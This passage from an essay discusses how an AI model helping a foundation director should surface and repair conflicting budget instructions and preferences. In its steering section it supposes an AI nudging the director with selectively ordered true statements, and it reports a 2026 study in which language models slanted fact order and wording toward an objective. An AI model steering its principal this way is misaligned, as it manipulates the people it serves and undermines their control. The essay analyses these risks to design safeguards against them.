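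Someone other than the AI must also keep the list of shams and complete it before the reports go out. Otherwise, if the director caught the AI in a false claim, the AI could say it was only a test.

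## Repairing the conflict or keeping it

Suppose the director has read the emails, checked the sum and agreed that no budget can meet all four instructions. At least one instruction has to change, but the sum gives no reason to change one rather than another. The sum would be just as correct if the director cared only about schools or only about the North.

The simplest repairs are the four correction sets, each of which drops a single instruction: the quota for the North, the quota for schools, the quota for core costs, or the ban on double counting. Dropping a whole quota is drastic when the budget is only five points short. The director could instead:

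- lower any one quota by five points;
- make smaller cuts to two or three quotas that add up to five points;
- keep the ban but exempt grants worth 5% of the budget, which may then count toward two quotas.

One condition covers all of these. If N, S and C are the three quotas and D is the share of the budget that may count a second time, the foundation needs

N + S + C − D ≤ 100.

The director's instructions give a total of 40 + 35 + 30 − 0 = 105. Any change that lowers the total to 100 ends the conflict.

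### What counts as the smallest repair

It seems natural to change as little as possible, but "little" can mean several things.

| Meaning of "smallest" | Repair |
| --- | --- |
| Fewest instructions changed | Any one of the four |
| Smallest fraction cut from a single quota | The North falls from 40% to 35%, a cut of one eighth |
| Smallest cut, in points, to the quota that loses most | Each quota loses 1⅔ points |
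| No quota lowered | Grants worth 5% of the budget count twice |

Each of these rules contains a judgement about what matters, so an AI that offers "the smallest repair" has made one of those judgements for the director. The first rule treats a bookkeeping rule as equal to a quota for schools. The second favours cutting the largest quota, which may be the largest because the director cares about it most. The third spreads the loss evenly, although charities may be unable to pay slightly less rent.

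The same problem arises with preferences. niplav, who writes on the forum LessWrong, compares two ways of turning inconsistent preferences into a ranking. Both start from a diagram in which each option is a point, and an arrow runs from one option to another when someone prefers the first.

The first method changes as few arrows as possible. For the academic who prefers contract A to B, B to C and C to A, reversing any one preference removes the conflict, so the rankings A-B-C, B-C-A and C-A-B tie. Each puts a different contract first, so whoever breaks the tie chooses the academic's job. If someone has stated no preferences among five options, all 120 possible rankings tie. Finding even one ranking that changes the fewest arrows is NP-hard, as is finding the smallest conflicting set.

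The second method, HodgeRank, can also use the strength of each preference. Suppose the academic would pay $20 to have A instead of B, $20 to have B instead of C, and $50 to have C instead of A. HodgeRank gives each contract a score so that the differences between scores come as close as possible to these amounts, measured by the sum of the squared errors. With an amount for every pair, the calculation is short:

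- A: (20 − 50) / 3 = −10
- B: (20 − 20) / 3 = 0
- C: (50 − 20) / 3 = 10

The ranking is C-B-A, which keeps the strongest preference but reverses the other two, whereas the first method would reverse only one. If the three amounts were equal, every score would be zero, and an academic with three definite preferences would appear to have none. HodgeRank is fast and gives a single answer if ties are allowed. But niplav shows that when HodgeRank combines several voters' ratings, one voter can change the result by exaggerating.

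niplav also asks whether a repair leaves the consistent parts of someone's preferences alone. A person may rank fruit consistently and dairy products consistently, and contradict themselves only about food in general. Neither method always preserves such parts. The first will reverse a preference that belongs to two cycles because that ends both at once. It would drop the quota for the North from the list of thirteen instructions for the same reason. niplav proved that if a method keeps every consistent part in at least one of the rankings it suggests, the number of suggestions can grow exponentially with the number of options.

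### Steering with true statements

An AI that favours one repair can often get people to choose it without saying anything false. For example, the list of thirteen instructions includes one to give at least 65% to regions other than the North. Suppose the AI first reports only the conflict among the original four instructions and lists "drop the schools quota" as its first suggestion, and the director agrees. The AI then reports that the North and the other regions still need 105% between them, and the director drops the quota for the North.

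Both reports were true. But without the quota for the North, schools and core costs need only 65% of the budget, so the director could have kept the schools quota. If the AI doesn't mention this, schools lose their quota unnecessarily.

Groups can be influenced in the same way. *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) grew out of a large flying club's plan to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. The researchers were members with their own preferences and a chance to shape the agenda. They concluded that, in some circumstances, controlling the agenda seems to be enough to control a group's decision.

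*Humans are not agents*, a blog post about AI control, describes a similar problem for a person who doesn't want to live past a hundred but every year wants to live until the next. The person must soon meet one of two philosophers. One recommends following long-term preferences, and the other recommends following short-term ones. The first one they meet will win them over for good, so whoever arranges the meeting decides which preference survives. An honest AI has much the same difficulty, because it has to mention some conflict first and put some repair at the top of the list.

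Language models already change the order and wording of facts when they have an objective. In *JANUS*, Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026) gave 12 model versions 160 scenarios, each with three facts in favour of a decision and three against. Each model wrote a neutral summary and another for an institution with an objective, such as higher enrolment. Even with an objective, the models included more than 98% of the facts on each side. But the share of pairs in which the favourable fact came before the unfavourable one rose by about 11 percentage points on average. Every model also worded the facts more favourably, according to a small language model that judged the wording.

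The experiment shows that checking whether a report is accurate and complete can miss the slant, because calling a cost "just $8,900" makes it sound small but leaves the figure correct. It doesn't show that models would slant a report unprompted, since the prompts gave them these objectives.

### Making the choice harder to steer

The director can start by proposing a repair before seeing the AI's list. In *First Impressions*, Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026) asked 278 people to judge Amazon products using an AI summary and customer reviews, in one order or the other. The first source anchored people's judgements. The summary had more influence when it came first, while the reviews had about the same influence in either position. People rated the reviews as more helpful and often underestimated the summaries' effect.

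Judging a dog lead for a friend is very different from cutting a grants budget. Still, the result suggests that the director may not notice how much the AI's first suggestion matters. A director who has already written "lower the North to 35%" has at least one option that the AI didn't choose.

The AI can then check the proposal. It should show any conflict that remains and, if the proposal gives up more than necessary, say which instruction can be restored. Repeating this second check after every later change would have brought back the schools quota in the example.

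Next, the director should see all the minimal repairs and the option of changing nothing. For the foundation, this means the four correction sets and the condition on N, S, C and D, from which the director can work out any softer repair. Some lists would be too long to read. For example, if the director has promised at least 10% to each of twenty programmes and banned double counting, there are 184,757 correction sets. But one sentence describes them all: "Drop the ban, or choose ten programmes to keep." The AI then doesn't have to choose a few examples, so it can't influence the director through that choice.

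A short list of repairs should be in random order, because people tend to choose items near the top. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) cites studies of search results that found this bias, and reports that it was stronger in people than in AI agents when each chose independently. A random order stops the AI from deciding which repair benefits from the bias, though the bias remains. A separate program has to choose the order, since an AI that did so could keep reshuffling until its favourite came first.

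Randomizing the order also lets a developer measure the position bias. If people choose the first of four repairs 40% of the time, rather than the 25% expected without bias, the repair's position accounts for the other 15 percentage points.

None of this prevents slanted wording, so the AI should describe every repair with the same template, such as "If you drop the schools quota, the other two quotas need 70% of the budget."

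### Does a principal have to be consistent?

A principal might ask why their wishes should be consistent at all. The reason is practical in the case of the quotas, since every possible budget breaks at least one instruction. It is less obvious why preferences should be consistent, and philosophers disagree about the answer.

Savage thought that inconsistent preferences were much like contradictory beliefs. Dietrich and colleagues quote his account of noticing a cycle among three of his own preferences. The cycle made him uncomfortable, and when he compared the three side by side, he found that he no longer held at least one of them.

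To explain how a preference could be an error, Savage described a man buying a car for $2,134.56. Adding a radio would raise the price to $2,228.41, and the difference seems trifling to him. But he realises that if he already owned the car, he wouldn't pay $93.85 for a radio. Savage concluded that wanting the radio was the error. The man could equally decide that a radio is worth $93.85 and that he should buy one in either case. As Dietrich and colleagues point out, Savage never explained why one comparison was right and the other wrong.

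The philosopher John Broome, who devised the example of Maurice's holidays, doubts that people can reason their way to consistency just by accepting that rationality requires it. Such a requirement limits which attitudes a person may hold at the same time. To reason, a person has to form a new attitude from ones they already have, using a rule that seems right to them, and believing in the requirement doesn't supply such a rule.

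Preference cycles pose a further difficulty. The rule against them forbids a preference, but in Broome's account, reasoning can only add preferences, not remove them. He thinks automatic mental processes normally keep people consistent, though he says little about how they work.

Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage avoided this problem because he reasoned about the tickets in his table and never used "I ought to be consistent" as a premise. This reasoning gave him a new preference that contradicted his old one, and the old one then disappeared without further reasoning.

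They don't think this entitles anyone to correct other people's choices. Another person could follow every step, notice the contradiction, and lose the new preference instead of the old one. The old preference might also come back when that person saw the gambles in their original form. Savage kept the new preference because he approved of his table as a way of looking at the problem, and other people may not.

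This seems right, and it means an AI can find an inconsistency without finding out which preference is the mistake. Showing the director Savage's table of tickets is also risky, because the table can favour one repair. The AI should show it next to the original descriptions and ask the director which way of seeing the decision they stand by.

Broome's problem is less serious for instructions, because the director can withdraw one just by deciding to. But withdrawing the schools quota won't stop the director from wanting more money for schools. The director may express that wish in a new instruction a month later, so the AI should compare new instructions with withdrawn ones.

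### Keeping a conflict on purpose

A principal may sensibly leave a known conflict alone if the situation that causes it is unlikely. The philosopher Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed calling a set of rules consistent if there is a possible world in which people can obey them all in every circumstance. The foundation's rules about emergency requests and the treasurer's signature are consistent by this definition, because there is a possible world in which no large request ever arrives at the wrong time.

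The director may not want to weaken either rule for something that might happen once in ten years. Letting a second trustee sign when the treasurer is away would make the situation even rarer. Likewise, the person who doesn't want to live past a hundred doesn't need to settle the matter at forty, and an AI has no good reason to press them.

Even when a conflict does arise, dropping a rule can be the wrong response. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Dilemmas* discusses Sophie, whom a guard forces to choose which of her two children will die. If she refuses, he will have both killed. The same moral principle requires her to save each child, and she can't save both, but that doesn't give her a reason to abandon it. In a much milder case, the foundation might receive two emergency requests when its staff have time to assess only one within 48 hours, and the 48-hour rule would still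 be a good one.

The quotas conflict in every budget, so the director can't hope to avoid the problem. The director may still have a reason to keep all three. Each stands for something the director values, and keeping it on the list makes any shortfall visible, so the quota that goes unmet this year can come first next year. The gambling experiments suggest that people sometimes keep an inconsistency deliberately.

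But if the director keeps the quotas and says nothing more, the AI will decide which one to miss. The director should therefore add an instruction, such as "share the shortfall equally" or "ask the trustees". Strictly speaking, this turns the quotas into targets and ends the conflict, but the director doesn't have to give up any of the three aims.

The AI should record a decision to keep a conflict, so that it doesn't report the same one every month. It should raise the conflict again if circumstances change, for example if the treasurer starts signing only once a month.

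### What the AI may do in the meantime

Grant applications will keep arriving while the director thinks, and the AI can go on working if it does only what all the repairs have in common. The eight instructions outside the conflict still apply. None of the four conflicting instructions is certain to survive, because each repair drops a different one. But every repair that drops a single instruction keeps at least two of the three quotas.

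A grant that fits two of the quotas is therefore useful under all four repairs. For example, a grant to a school in the North still counts toward either the schools quota or the North quota if the director drops the other. The AI could spend up to 35% of the budget on schools in the North before the director decides.

A looser rule would allow any spending that leaves every repair possible. If the AI lists each grant under one quota and spends nothing on other purposes, the limits are as follows.

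| Quota | Most the AI can spend before the decision | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| North | 35% | If the director drops this quota, the other two need 65% |
| Schools | 30% | If the director drops this quota, the other two need 70% |
| Core costs | 25% | If the director drops this quota, the other two need 75% |

These limits add up to 90% of the budget. The remaining 10% is enough to raise any two quotas to their full amounts, or all three if the director drops the ban.

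Under the looser rule, a repair can still be possible but come too late to be useful. A director who drops the quota for the North may want to spend the freed 35% elsewhere after the AI has already spent it in the North. The AI should therefore begin with grants that fit two quotas and ask for a decision before going much further.

Different repairs to the same preferences can also agree in part. niplav proved that if every option in one group beats every option in another, the fewest-changes method always ranks the first group above the second. So if the academic prefers all three contracts to unemployment, each of the closest rankings will put all three above unemployment. An AI could tell the dean that the academic wants the job, but it shouldn't sign a contract for the academic.

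The AI should wait when its next step would rule out a repair and could not be undone, such as spending the last 10% of the budget or promising a charity a fixed share for five years. It should also wait if one of the conflicting instructions forbids it to act without approval. A database migration done a week late is usually easier to put right than an unauthorised one.

Sometimes waiting also breaks an instruction. If the emergency request for $15,000 arrives on a Saturday, waiting until Friday for the treasurer breaks the 48-hour rule. The AI then has to contact the director at once, and the director should have told it in advance what to do if nobody answers. The budget has a deadline too, because money unspent at the end of the year counts toward none of the quotas. So when the AI reports the conflict, it should say when it expects to run out of grants that are useful whichever repair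 is chosen.
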